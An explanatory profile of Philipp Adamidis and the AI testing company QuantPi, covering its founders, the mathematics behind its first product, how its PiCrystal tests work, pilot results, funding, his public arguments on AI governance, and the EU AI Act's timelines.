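# Philipp Adamidis, co-founder and CEO of the AI testing company QuantPi

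## Who is Philipp Adamidis, and how did he come to co-found QuantPi?

Philipp Adamidis is the co-founder and chief executive of QuantPi, a company in Saarbrücken, Germany, that sells software for testing AI systems and managing their use inside organisations. He has degrees in business, and started the company in 2020 with Antoine Gautier, a mathematician, and Artur Suleymanov, a computer scientist.

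AI testing means measuring how an AI system behaves on inputs that the tester chooses. For example, a tester can measure the accuracy of a system that scores loan applications by running it on old applications whose outcomes the bank already knows and counting the mistakes. The tester can also check stability by changing one minor detail in an application and seeing whether the score jumps, and check fairness by comparing the error rates for men and women. None of these tests require the tester to understand how the system works internally. This is useful for testing neural networks, which turn inputs into outputs through a very large number of learned weights. An engineer who reads all the weights still may not learn why one applicant failed. Such a system is called a black box because people can observe its inputs and outputs, but how it gets from one to the other is hard to understand.

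QuantPi began with explainability, the degree to which people can understand why an AI system gave a particular output. A system may score well on every test and still be opaque. QuantPi now presents itself mainly as a company for AI testing and AI governance. AI governance covers an organisation's rules, roles and records for deciding which AI systems it uses and on what conditions.

The CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security and the European Union both come up repeatedly in QuantPi's history. CISPA is a publicly funded research centre in Saarbrücken that also helps researchers start companies. The EU creates part of the demand for QuantPi's product through its AI Act, which sets duties according to the risk of a system's use and strictly regulates some uses, such as recruitment. When QuantPi won EU funding in February 2024, CISPA listed checks against EU standards as one of the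 uses of the company's platform.

### Education and earlier work

Published accounts of Adamidis's education differ. The Org's *Philipp Adamidis*, an online staff directory entry, lists a Bachelor of Science in business administration from Saarland University and studies in an unspecified subject at the Université libre de Bruxelles. According to Built In's *Philipp Adamidis*, an author profile on a technology site, he has a master's in business from Saarland University. dfv Euro Finance's *Philipp Adamidis*, a conference biography, lists an MBA without naming a university.

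All of these could be true at once. A student can take a bachelor's and then a master's at the same university, and a conference organiser could easily shorten "master's in business administration" to "MBA", although an MBA is normally a separate degree for people with work experience. me.sh's *Philipp Adamidis* is consistent with this, since it lists both a bachelor's and a master's from Saarland and says he studied medicine in Brussels. But that profile is unsigned and consists largely of generic praise, so it isn't enough to settle the matter. None of the four sources gives a graduation year.

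According to a dfv Euro Finance conference biography, Adamidis started his first business at 16, but the biography doesn't name the business or describe what it did. He has worked in technology since 2017, according to Built In. The Org lists three jobs without dates: chief executive of Symplatonix Software, a company in a German legal form for founders with very little capital; research assistant at DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence; and incubation manager at IT Inkubator.

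An incubator helps people turn an idea into a company, usually before the idea earns any money. CISPA runs an incubator separate from IT Inkubator, and its *Startups and Entrepreneurship* describes typical incubator work: coaching on ideas and product development, finding staff for new teams, and searching for co-founders. Adamidis both managed incubation and was an "entrepreneur in residence" at IT Inkubator, a title incubators generally give to a founder they host while he works on a venture.

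The Org gives one date range, October 2018 to June 2021, for both that residency and his co-founding of a startup named Laneflare, so it is unclear whether both lasted the whole time. It is also unclear what Laneflare made, since the description on me.sh, "enhancing technological access and usability", could apply to almost any software company.

From December 2018 to April 2020, Adamidis also worked at Saarland University's office for knowledge and technology transfer, where he was responsible for information technology. According to The Org, his task was to establish business relations between industry partners and research institutions. A transfer office looks for uses for university research outside the university. It may introduce a manufacturer with a technical problem to a laboratory that studies such problems, or help a researcher license an invention or found a company. At CISPA,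 joint research with firms, from startups to large companies, is a main part of technology transfer.

The Laneflare dates cover his whole time at the transfer office and extend fourteen months past April 2020, when he started at QuantPi, according to The Org. He may have worked on both companies at once, or the Laneflare end date may only mark when he formally closed that company.

Most of these jobs lay between research and business, and Adamidis may have met his co-founders through them. Gautier was finishing a doctorate at the university while Adamidis worked in its transfer office, and Suleymanov had been a software engineer at IT Inkubator, where Adamidis also worked. The connection is an inference from their shared employers. When Adamidis spoke to CISPA about the company in January 2022, he discussed the product and the need for it, but not how the team came together.

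### The three founders

Gautier, who became QuantPi's chief scientist, brought the mathematics. According to The Org's *Antoine Gautier*, he took his first two degrees at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, then worked from 2014 to 2019 on a doctorate in mathematics at Saarland University under Matthias Hein, who led its machine learning group. Suleymanov, the chief technology officer, has a bachelor's in applied mathematics and informatics from Lomonosov Moscow State University and a master's in computer science from Saarland. The Org's *Artur Suleymanov* also lists a year of research on machine learning for biological data, and engineering work on fitness training software and computer vision. Adamidis brought experience of starting companies and of dealing with firms and laboratories.

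All accounts date QuantPi's founding to 2020. The Org lists January start dates for Gautier and Suleymanov and an April start date for Adamidis, who left the transfer office that month. The two technical founders may have begun without him, or the three may have filled in their profiles differently.

Sources also differ on where the company came from. CISPA lists QuantPi as its spin-off, and dfv Euro Finance writes that Adamidis spun it off from CISPA. The company's own description on the jobs site Politjobs names both CISPA and Saarland University. Naming both fits the founders' careers better, since their entries on The Org list no post at CISPA for any of them, and Gautier's papers from his doctoral years give Saarland University as his affiliation. CISPA's documented role is its support for the new company.

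### Gautier's mathematics and the first product

Gautier's doctoral research extended a theorem more than a century old, and ranking is the easiest way into it. Suppose that someone wants to score the people in a network by importance, and decides that a person is important if connected to other important people. This sounds circular, but it can be written as an equation. Let xᵢ be the score of person i and Aᵢⱼ the strength of the tie between i and j. Then require, for some positive number λ,

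λxᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼxⱼ

so that each score is proportional to the sum of the neighbours' scores, weighted by the ties. A list of scores that satisfies this is an eigenvector of the matrix A. In 1907 Oskar Perron proved, for a class of matrices without negative entries, that a solution with all scores positive exists and that it is unique apart from its overall scale. Georg Frobenius widened the class a year later, as *Linear mappings*, a short history on the website of the mathematician Francesco Tudisco, recounts. A computer can find the scores by starting from a positive guess and applying the matrix over and over. Google's PageRank belongs to the same family of methods.

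Many networks contain several kinds of tie, each forming a layer. Cities, for example, have roads, railways and flights between them. Adding the layers together and ranking as before treats every layer as equally important, while ranking each layer separately means someone must decide how much each should count. Tudisco, Arrigo and Gautier (2017), in *Node and layer eigenvector centralities for multiplex networks*, proposed a method that scores nodes and layers at the same time, using the data to set the layer weights. It also works when parts of the network have no connection to one another, which is common in real data and leaves many older measures without a well-defined answer. However, the equations are no longer linear, and the classical theorem for matrices does not cover them.

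The theorem that does is in Gautier, Tudisco and Hein's *The Perron-Frobenius theorem for multi-homogeneous mappings* (2018). They consider a rule that takes several groups of positive numbers, such as node scores and layer scores, and returns new values for each group. Larger inputs must never give smaller outputs, and multiplying one group by some factor must multiply each group of outputs by a fixed power of that factor. The exponents form a small matrix with one row and one column for each group, and much depends on its spectral radius, the size of its largest eigenvalue.

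If the spectral radius is below 1, each application of the rule brings any two candidate solutions closer together, using a distance that compares only their proportions. There is then exactly one positive solution, up to scale, and repeating the rule leads to it from any positive starting point. For example, suppose there are two groups, and doubling the values in either one multiplies the new values of the other by √2, or 2 to the power ½, and leaves its own new values unchanged. The spectral radius is ½, and the distance at least halves at every step.

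Gautier had also applied related mathematics to neural networks. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights in small steps and may stop at weights that are better than any nearby but not the best possible. Gautier, Nguyen and Hein (2016), in *Globally Optimal Training of Generalized Polynomial Neural Networks with Nonlinear Spectral Methods*, proved that for one class of networks their method always finds the best weights if the spectral radius of a small matrix is below 1. Users can check this condition before training and have no learning rate to tune. But the method is heavily restricted, because the data and weights cannot be negative, the objective it maximises is non-standard, and a useful classifier needs a different exponent for every hidden unit. In the experiments, networks with one or two hidden layers gave competitive results on a few public datasets.

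QuantPi's first product was AutoXAI ("XAI" stands for "explainable AI"). Theobald (2022), in *CISPA start-up QuantPi explains how machines think*, which CISPA published that January, traces the program to a theory for modelling complex networks from Gautier's dissertation. She writes that the three founders used this theory to develop a method for making the decisions of AI systems comprehensible. The software analysed and monitored a customer's models, whatever their learning algorithm, and showed which data and criteria had gone into a decision.

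How the theory became the product is less clear. The work on layered networks is the closest match to Theobald's description, but it ranks the parts of a network whose ties are already known. The training guarantee applies to a narrow kind of model that few customers would have, whereas AutoXAI had to work on any model. The connection may be that explaining a decision also involves ranking the inputs that influenced it, but this is a guess, and Theobald gives no technical detail that would confirm it.

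### CISPA's support and the case for opening the black box

CISPA's incubator started in 2019 and was still new when QuantPi arrived. Theobald reports that the incubator and CISPA's technology transfer team gave the founders workshops and helped them apply to StartUpSecure, the German federal research ministry's programme for IT security startups. According to ATHENE, the research centre that hosts the Darmstadt incubator, the programme pays for incubators in Darmstadt, Saarbrücken, Karlsruhe and Bochum. It also funds teams directly, in two phases. Hannover Messe's *Startups to promote IT security* describes a development phase, in which the team works out the technology and writes a business plan, and a founding phase, which supports marketing and sales. Theobald does not say whether QuantPi's application succeeded.

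Jilles Vreeken, a CISPA professor who works on trustworthy AI, sat on the company's advisory board. The team planned later research with Frank Wilhelm-Mauch, a physicist at Saarland University, on explaining AI that runs on quantum computers.

Adamidis made the case for the product himself in Theobald's article. "You often just don't know exactly what AI has learned", he said, or how it arrives at its predictions. He thought companies would otherwise find far more uses for AI, but "the lack of transparency and explainability can become a legal and economic ...". Theobald adds that many companies fail to turn AI prototypes into working products for this reason.

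He did not spell out the two risks, but they are easy to illustrate. A bank that cannot explain why its system refused a loan is in a weak position if the applicant sues. A manufacturer that cannot tell what its model has learned may shelve it after paying for its development, or use it and discover a fault later. Adamidis named no law, gave no figures and described no company that had run into either problem. Prototypes also fail for other reasons, such as poor data or high running costs, and his remarks do not show how much of the failure is due to opacity. QuantPi, which then had 12 employees and some pilot projects, was selling software to solve the problem he described.

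## What has QuantPi built and tested under his leadership?

At the start of 2022, QuantPi sold software that explained the decisions of AI systems. By 2025 its main technology was PiCrystal, an engine that generates test suites and measures how a system behaves on them. A second product, the AI Hub, handles compliance. Adamidis led the company through this change, but published accounts rarely separate his decisions from the company's. Most public explanations of the testing come from Lukas Bieringer, QuantPi's chief operating officer in 2022 and later its head of policy and grants.

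### From explanations to tests

PiCrystal was originally the name of an explanation tool. Creative Destruction Lab's *QuantPi*, an undated profile from a startup programme that Adamidis attended, describes the tool as a way to split existing explanation algorithms into building blocks and reassemble them into new ones. The profile probably dates from the AutoXAI period, since it presents QuantPi as an explainability company and does not mention testing.

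Explaining an AI model and testing it can involve similar techniques. Many explanation methods alter part of an input, run the model again and record how the output changes. To explain a refused loan, for example, an analyst might raise the applicant's income until the model's decision changes. Stability tests alter inputs in the same way. QuantPi could therefore have kept much of its early work, although it has not published what it reused.

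By October 2022 the company was selling a "Responsible AI platform". According to the news site EU-Startups, the platform collected records and measurements about a customer's AI systems to help the customer find and reduce legal, commercial, ethical and reputational risks. Generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, then became the platform's main target. *QuantPi*, a sponsor page from the computer maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise, also lists computer vision, AI agents and classical machine learning among the systems the platform can test.

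Less is public about the AI Hub. Extruct AI's *QuantPi Analysis*, a company directory entry, describes it only as compliance support. *QuantPi Platform for AI Risk Management*, an entry in the OECD's public catalogue of AI tools, gives the fullest description of the platform's compliance functions. A customer can connect its own risk rules to measurements or start from a prepared set such as the "EU AI Act Package". The OECD does not vet these entries, and QuantPi appears to have written this one.

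### Funding, size and control

QuantPi raised 2.5 million euros in October 2022 in a pre-seed round, an early sale of shares to outside investors. *Successful funding round for QuantPi* (Müller, 2022) reports that the Berlin venture capital firm Capnamic led the round. First Momentum and several individuals also invested, including Ash Fontana, who wrote a book on AI companies. QuantPi planned to hire, bring its platform to market and develop uses in finance, autonomous driving and health.

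In February 2024, QuantPi won a grant of the same size from the European Innovation Council (EIC), an EU body that funds young technology companies. According to *EU investment boosts QuantPi's mission for trustworthy AI technology* (Müller, 2024), about 45 of the 648 complete applications succeeded, or 7 percent. The money was for an automated platform to manage the risks of generative AI. Adamidis said the company would use it to support safe AI "without slowing down progress".

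The EIC may also have had the option to buy shares. CORDIS's *First risk management platform for generative AI testing*, the project's record in the EU's research database, lists the award under "blended finance", a scheme that can combine a grant with an equity investment. But Müller mentions only the grant, and as of June 2026, Tech.eu's *QuantPi*, a funding database entry, listed no EIC investment and no round after October 2022. Private companies can raise money without announcing it, so the entry is fairly weak evidence that no later round took place.

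The company's current size and ownership are also unclear. Extruct AI lists 11 to 50 employees, a range too wide to show how much QuantPi has grown since January 2022, when it had 12. The founders and the 2022 investors presumably all hold shares, but the split is not public. dfv Euro Finance still named Adamidis as co-founder and CEO on a speaker page that was online in July 2026, but the page is undated and does not confirm that he holds the post in late 2026.

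### How a PiCrystal test works

QuantPi described its method in CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, which covers the first year of the EIC project (February 2024 to January 2025). The tester begins with scenarios, the situations in which the system has to work, and represents them with data. For an insurer's chatbot, the data might be 100 customer questions with correct answers. The tester then chooses three kinds of function. AI Verify Foundation's *Unique x QuantPi* (2025), a case study from a Singapore testing initiative, defines them more fully.

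An embedder extracts a property from each piece of data. One embedder might label the questions put to the chatbot by length and another by topic, so the tester can see whether the chatbot does worse on long questions or on questions about car insurance. In machine learning, "embedding" usually means turning something into a list of numbers, but the case study uses the word more loosely and also calls embedders categorisers or annotators.

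A perturber modifies the input, for example by adding typing errors to a question without changing its meaning. A robust chatbot should still give the same answer. Bieringer considers inconsistent answers of this kind the most typical failure of generative AI. He says in CORDIS's *AI risk tests expose hidden flaws in generative AI* that systems often give materially different outputs when the phrasing, language or context changes.

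A metric takes the model, a dataset and any settings the test needs, and returns one or more numbers, such as the share of correct answers. PiCrystal combines the chosen embedders, perturbers and metrics into a test suite. The tester can run the same suite on any other model with the same kinds of input and output. A tester can therefore compare two suppliers' chatbots on equal terms without access to their internal workings.

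QuantPi claims that PiCrystal delivers results more than five times faster than assessing each risk individually, because it avoids redundant calculations. An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose the insurer's tester has 100 questions, four embedders, three metrics, and four versions of each question (the original and three perturbed copies). Running every combination separately takes 4 × 3 × 4 = 48 tests of 100 queries each, or 4,800 queries. But the chatbot's answer doesn't depend on the label or metric applied afterwards, so a tester who saves the answers needs only 400 queries.

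Any engineer could get the twelvefold saving in this example by storing the answers. QuantPi's figure therefore depends heavily on how inefficient the alternative is, and the project report does not describe the systems or the baseline behind it. The company also has not disclosed how PiCrystal selects which combinations to run or how it minimizes the number of queries.

In the last step, the platform turns the measurements into technical documentation and reports for certification and audits, linked to legal requirements. QuantPi claims to assess conformance with more than 100 standards and regulations, including the EU AI Act. The project objective published by CORDIS already included that figure, so it is not a result of the first year's work. The company has not published the full list or the rules for matching clauses to measurements.

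Those rules matter because laws seldom specify a metric. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, but somebody has to decide how to measure accuracy and what score is appropriate. Harmonised standards, which translate EU law into technical requirements, are supposed to help, but Bieringer says they are still missing for generative systems. Until they exist, a report linked to the AI Act depends partly on how QuantPi interprets the Act.

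### A pilot with an assistant for bankers

The fullest public account of a PiCrystal test comes from a pilot that the AI Verify Foundation ran between February and May 2025. According to Unique's *AI Verify Foundation*, the pilot paired 17 generative AI applications with 16 testing firms. QuantPi was paired with Unique, which makes AI software for financial firms. Unique's Investment Research Assistant helps bankers search for stocks, read fact sheets and write recommendations to clients. It retrieves relevant passages from documents, and a language model then writes an answer from them.

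QuantPi tested the written answers with two metrics. The first, cosine similarity, compares an answer with a reference answer. A program converts each text into a vector, a list of numbers meant to capture its meaning, and computes

cos θ = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where a and b are the two vectors. The result is 1 if they point in the same direction and lower as they diverge. QuantPi counted the share of answers that passed 0.4 and the share that passed 0.8. The metric recognises a correct answer in different words, but it can also give a high score to a wrong one, since "buy this stock" and "do not buy this stock" are similar texts.

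The second metric, faithfulness, checks for invented content. A language model splits the answer into separate claims and looks for each in the retrieved passages. If eight of ten claims appear there, the score is 0.8. A high score means the assistant stayed close to its sources, but those sources may be out of date or irrelevant to the question. The model doing the checking can also make mistakes.

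QuantPi tested Unique's document search separately, because good answer-writing cannot make up for a search that misses the right document. The search returned ten passages for each question. One metric checked whether any of them was relevant. Another scored the rank of the first relevant passage, with 1 for first place, ½ for second and ⅓ for third. A third measured how many words of the reference answer appeared in the best-matching passage, and QuantPi judged it the most suitable after the assessment. Choosing a metric after the assessment is reasonable in a pilot, but in a pass-or-fail product test it would let the tester pick the metric with the best result.

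The team had about 100 anonymised samples from Unique and made 100 more by modifying them. The modified samples help test robustness, but they add little information about accuracy on new questions because they are variants of questions already in the set. AI Verify Foundation reports that the results had low statistical significance, and it publishes no scores. It adds that a score of 0.4 is hard to judge without a comparable application.

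The tests also covered only some of the risks the two companies had listed. The pilot concentrated on accuracy and invented content, but the companies were also worried about recommending products that a client is not allowed to buy, giving worse advice to some groups, and disclosing too much about a client. Testing for bias was difficult partly because regulation prevents companies from collecting some of the necessary information, such as ethnicity.

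In January 2022 Bieringer told Theobald that "if everything works out", customers would need no help with implementation from 2023, because the software would adapt to their models automatically. In the 2025 pilot, QuantPi's staff still spent 60 hours on setup, execution and analysis. Unique's technical team spent another 12 hours connecting the systems and preparing data, and its subject experts spent 4 hours reviewing material and writing reference answers.

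The comparison is not entirely fair to Bieringer. He was talking about AutoXAI before the company focused on generative AI, QuantPi was an outside tester in the pilot, and the 60 hours include analysis that a customer might do itself. Still, the pilot was far from a product that installs itself. Much of the difficulty was in finding test data and arranging secure access, which better software would only partly solve.

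The company's catalogue entry claims more modestly that the platform shortens the work "from months to days". The pilot took the teams 76 hours, or nine and a half working days, spread over a longer period. Nobody measured how long the same assessment would have taken without PiCrystal.

### The Stepstone test and the problem of small groups

QuantPi and TÜV AI.Lab, an AI assurance laboratory, also tested a system that uses a language model to recommend candidates on the job site Stepstone. CORDIS describes the work as a "proof-of-value" case, a trial meant to show a customer what the product can do. HPE lists a white paper by the three organisations, "Bias in HR", which probably covers the same work.

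The one lesson CORDIS reports from the test is that datasets for testing employment systems must be large and representative enough for intersectional testing, which examines combinations of characteristics, such as being an older woman, as well as each characteristic separately. CORDIS gives no scores or sample sizes, and there is no published finding on whether Stepstone's recommender was biased.

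An invented example shows why the combinations matter. Suppose a recommender assesses 400 applicants, 100 in each of four groups, and recommends the following numbers:

| | Women | Men | Rate by age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 50% |
| Older | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 50% |
| Rate by sex | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Young women are 20 points ahead of young men, and older women are 20 points behind older men. These gaps cancel out in the averages, so a tester who compares only women with men, or only younger with older applicants, finds no difference.

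If each group had only 10 applicants, with 6, 4, 4 and 6 recommended, the percentages would be the same but would be much weaker evidence. If the recommender gave every applicant a 50 percent chance of being recommended, luck alone would produce a gap of at least 20 points between young women and young men, in either direction, about half the time. With 100 applicants in each group, it would do so only about six times in a thousand.

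A tester needs roughly 95 applicants per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap between 60 and 40 percent at the usual significance level. The total grows quickly as the tester adds characteristics. Two sexes, two age bands and five ethnic groups make 20 combinations, which require about 1,900 applicants if the groups are equal in size. Real groups are unequal, so a file of 10,000 applications may still contain only a dozen people from the smallest one. A score for that group would be unreliable, even though automated testing makes it easy to compute.

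### Human decisions, auditors and partners

A well-measured gap does not prove that a recommender is unfair, because the young women in the example may have been better qualified for the jobs. A company might compare recommendation rates only among qualified applicants, or check how often good candidates in each group are not recommended. The same system can be fair by one of these definitions and unfair by another, and PiCrystal cannot determine which definition is right.

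According to CORDIS, people still make this choice, define the system's intended use, set the acceptable threshold, and decide whether to deploy, delay or withdraw the system. In the example, a company that allows a gap of at most 10 points would pass the recommender if it applied the limit to sex and age separately, but would fail it on the same measurements if it applied the limit to the combined groups.

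These decisions also need revisiting, because a new model version, a revised prompt, or a change in the incoming data or the rules can invalidate old test results. For a system that changes every few weeks, the cost of repeating a test may matter more than the cost of running it once, which is the best argument for the automation QuantPi sells.

A data scientist may want to see every score for every subgroup, while a board wants a few indicators of the remaining risk. Bieringer believes every such view should come from the same statistical evidence, so that anyone can trace a statement to the board back to a particular test. He says many companies know the rules but cannot produce technical evidence that would satisfy an auditor or a notified body (an organisation authorised to check products against EU law). He gives no figures for how common this problem is, and QuantPi profits from it.

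In March 2024 QuantPi announced a partnership with BABL AI, a firm that has audited AI systems since 2018, under which customers could get BABL AI's audits through QuantPi's platform. In *BABL AI and QuantPi Announce Partnership* (Werner, 2024), BABL AI's chief executive, Shea Brown, said that his firm needed detailed visibility into its clients' systems and that the platform would provide it without disrupting their work. Adamidis called the combination "a truly holistic AI governance solution". The arrangement could save customers time, but an auditor who finds clients through a testing company has some reason not to criticise that company's tests. The two firms did not explain in the announcement how they would handle this, and they named no customers.

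HPE lists QuantPi as an event sponsor and mentions an HPE "solution brief" about the company, which suggests a commercial connection. HPE does not say whether it uses QuantPi's software or sells it to customers.

The chip maker NVIDIA has confirmed that it uses QuantPi's technology. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), an NVIDIA document, explains that the overall scores from ordinary benchmarks do not reliably show where a model is weak. NVIDIA uses QuantPi's tools to run other AI models as embedders, which add context to the test data, and as perturbers, which add noise to test robustness. The document does not report any results from these tests or name the models tested. It gives Garak, a public tool for finding vulnerabilities in language models that NVIDIA runs and supports, the highest priority before a release.

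## What does he argue in public, and which public roles are documented?

In public, Adamidis has mainly argued that companies need AI testing. He made the case at greatest length in March 2025 in *Why You Need Collaborative AI Governance to Accelerate Adoption*, published on the technology site Built In (Adamidis, 2025). He argues that so many companies invest in AI and get little from it because their technical, compliance and business teams work separately.

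### The argument of the Built In article

Data scientists care most about a model's performance, compliance staff about the rules, and business leaders about return on investment. Adamidis doesn't want to remove these differences, but he thinks each group knows too little about what the others need, and that this slows projects down and undermines trust in the system.

He thinks trust in an AI system requires more than good performance in a controlled environment. A company also has to know how the system behaves in varied scenarios, whether it is biased, and how it handles edge cases. For example, a system that reads invoices might do well on printed ones but fail on a handwritten one in two currencies.

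The results then have to reach people with different needs. Compliance officers need audit documents and explanations of the model's behaviour. Business leaders want to know the effect on revenue and customers, and top management wants an overview of all current and upcoming systems. Adamidis says companies have handled this with endless meetings and manual reports. He recommends software that keeps the tests in one place and produces a separate report for each group.

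He also proposes an AI quality council, where staff from different departments discuss risks and settle conflicts, and employee training in what AI can and cannot do, including data quality, bias and ethics. More tentatively, he suggests a chief AI officer responsible for AI strategy across the company.

He gives no example of a company that did these things and then got more from AI. The article's evidence is mainly two figures about failure.

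### What the two figures show

The first figure is that only 26 percent of companies have the capabilities to move beyond proofs of concept (small trials of whether an idea works) and get tangible value from AI. It comes from *Where's the Value in AI?* by de Bellefonds, Charanya and colleagues (2024), a report from the consultancy BCG. BCG asked 1,000 senior executives in 59 countries to rate their own companies on 30 capabilities, then used the ratings to give each company a score from 0 to 100. The 26 percent are the companies that scored above 50.

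Adamidis quotes the figure correctly, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds. Executives rated their own firms, and the researchers gave more weight to capabilities that went with higher reported value, so the scoring method itself would tend to produce a link between high scores and higher reported value.

Adamidis adds that many of the difficulties come from people and processes, and treats this as a reason for collaborative governance. De Bellefonds and colleagues put about 70 percent of the difficulties under that heading, but it is very broad. The most common complaints under it were establishing the return on AI projects (66 percent of respondents) and prioritising them against other concerns (59 percent). Only 37 percent cited poor alignment and communication among leaders, the item closest to the separated teams he describes, while 46 percent cited security and compliance, which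 the report counts as a technology problem.

Governance does matter somewhat in the same report. The researchers used a regression to estimate which capabilities best predict that a company gains from AI. Responsible AI governance received 5.1 percent of the total importance, slightly more than model quality. A generous count that includes clear roles, a risk-aware culture and guardrails brings the share to about 24 percent. But companies with many AI systems in use have more reason to build governance, so success may come before governance. The report gives some support to this reading, because leading companies worry more about compliance and responsible AI while the others are still working on the basics.

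The second figure is weaker. Adamidis cites a report by the research firm Everest Group, without giving its title, for the claim that about 90 percent of generative AI projects failed to reach production, meaning real use. Everest Group's undated blog post *How To Achieve the Promise of Generative AI* puts the failure rate of pilots at "somewhere between 70 and 90%". AI, Data & Analytics Network's *Making Generative AI workable* traces the 90 percent to a Forbes column by Everest's chief executive, Peter Bendor-Samuel, who wrote that about 90 percent of pilots were unlikely to reach production in the near term. If Adamidis's figure comes from one of these sources, he presented either the top of a range or a near-term forecast as a count of failures.

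Other surveys report quite different results. Gartner's *Why 50% of GenAI Projects Fail* reports that companies abandoned at least 50 percent of projects after a proof of concept. Concentrix's *How to Move from AI Pilots to Scaled GenAI Adoption* reports that 27 percent of the more than 450 enterprises in a 2025 study with Everest Group had moved generative AI from testing to real use. But S&P Global (2025) found that most organisations investing in AI already had generative AI in production at the start of that year.

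Some of the disagreement arises because the surveys measure different things. Suppose ten companies each try ten chatbots, keep the best and drop the rest. Then 90 percent of the projects have failed, but every company has generative AI in production. The companies may have done nothing wrong, because the purpose of a cheap pilot is to find out which ideas to drop.

Neither of Adamidis's figures shows that poor governance is the cause. Gartner lists inadequate risk controls as one of four reasons for abandoned projects, along with poor data, rising costs and unclear business value. S&P Global lists skills shortages, a lack of targeted uses, rejection by users and poor accuracy. Better testing would help directly with accuracy and risk controls, but it would do little for projects that nobody needed.

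### The case for his view, and his interest in it

The best argument for his view holds without either figure. A bank, for example, might build a model to score loan applications. The data scientists show that it is accurate, and the business team plans a launch before a compliance officer asks whether the model makes more mistakes about older applicants. The team never kept the applicants' ages, so it has to find new data and repeat the tests. If the three groups had met at the start, the question would have taken an hour. The delay comes from how the bank organised the work, and a more accurate model would not have prevented it.

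A later BCG survey of 152 chief executives of large companies gives his argument some support. Only 30 percent included their human resources department in AI governance, compared with 82 percent who included technology, although 55 percent named redesigning people's work as a key barrier. His article's pessimism now looks slightly dated, since nearly nine in ten of these chief executives see savings or revenue from AI in at least some areas. They still struggle to spread those gains across the company, and the obstacle they name most often is organisational.

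Adamidis does not discuss the drawbacks of his remedies. A council can become one more committee that has to approve a project, and a chief AI officer can become a bottleneck. He is also too optimistic in expecting that councils will have "focused, productive, and unbiased" discussions if their members arrive with reports from governance software. The departments can still disagree about metrics and acceptable scores, and a dashboard that shows no problems can hide how weak a result is. For example, a board that saw only a green light for the Unique pilot would not know how little the results proved.

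QuantPi sells the kind of software he recommends. According to HPE's sponsor page, its platform brings transparency to a customer's whole AI portfolio, speeds up deployment and "fosters cross-functional collaboration", which is close to a summary of the article. He never names the product in the article, and a company could adopt all three of his proposals without buying anything from QuantPi. But he has a financial reason to see a lack of testing and coordination where another observer might see a weak business idea. Evidence from someone without that interest, such as a comparison of similar projects with and without a quality council, would support his argument much better than either figure.

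### Speed, safety and the risks he names

Adamidis has consistently presented safety and the spread of AI as compatible, and his claim has grown stronger. In January 2022 he described opaque models as an obstacle to wider use. In February 2024 he told Müller that the EU grant would support safe AI "without slowing down progress". A year later, in the Built In article, he argued that governance speeds up adoption.

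This is plausible when a company is holding back a model because it has doubts about it. A bank that is unsure about a sound model can launch it sooner with good test results. But tests also find faults, and then the bank may be right to delay or cancel the launch. Adamidis doesn't discuss such a case in the article or say how a company should choose when safety and speed conflict.

He names risks that companies face when they use AI: unreliable results, bias, breaches of regulation, and the legal and economic consequences of decisions that nobody can explain. In these statements he does not address loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, or catastrophic risks such as very large AI-assisted attacks. In 2022 he told CISPA that QuantPi's vision was for society to live "safely and empowered with intelligent machines", which is too general to count as a position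 on either. His silence is not evidence that he dismisses these risks, since they are largely outside the subject of an article about corporate adoption.

The Built In article appears to be his latest substantial statement in the press. He may have written more on LinkedIn or on QuantPi's own site.

### What the AI Act requires, and when

In the article, Adamidis writes about regulation only in general terms and does not mention the EU AI Act, which will determine how much testing many European companies have to do. *What Does EU AI Act Compliance Require?* (2026), a guide from the software company Docker, goes through the duties one by one. The heaviest fall on providers of high-risk systems, such as companies that sell software for ranking job applicants.

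Such a provider has to run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. It would list the ways the software could harm applicants, reduce those risks, and review the list as things change. Its training and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. For example, data on one engineering firm's past hires would be a poor basis for ranking nurses. The provider must also write technical documentation that lets an authority judge compliance, and the system must reach appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Robustness includes the stability QuantPi tests by altering inputs. A provider that breaches these requirements can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

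Testing software can measure accuracy and robustness, reveal gaps in the data and supply part of the documentation. Under the Act, a provider must also set up a quality management system, monitor the product after its sale, report serious incidents and design the product so that people can oversee it.

An employer that only uses the ranking software has lighter duties. According to Docker, it must follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, keep the system's logs for at least six months and inform the workers affected. An employer that sells the software under its own name or substantially modifies it takes on the provider's full duties.

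These rules for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include recruitment software. CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union* gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery, toys and lifts.

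FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, says the delay is meant to allow time for technical standards, guidelines and national authorities to be in place before enforcement begins. A company that pays for tests before harmonised standards exist may later find that the standard requires a different metric, so some customers will probably wait. Others may want help because the requirements are unclear, and a company that needs representative data on small groups of applicants cannot collect it in the final month before enforcement.

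Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), also from a law firm, notes that the amendments extend the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This change may make testing easier, since a lack of such data was one of the difficulties in QuantPi's pilot with Unique.

The delay is also a rough test of Adamidis's argument that testing speeds up adoption. If he is right, companies should keep paying for testing for commercial reasons, even with a later deadline. If sales mostly stop until late 2027, customers were mostly paying to comply with the law. QuantPi doesn't publish the sales figures needed to tell which is happening.

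### Public roles

Adamidis has been QuantPi's chief executive since April 2020 and seems to have few other public roles. Built In lists only the article of 26 March 2025 under his name. His speaker biography at dfv Euro Finance describes him as "a leading voice on responsible AI in Europe", but organisers write such biographies to promote their speakers, and this one doesn't mention an event or topic for a talk.

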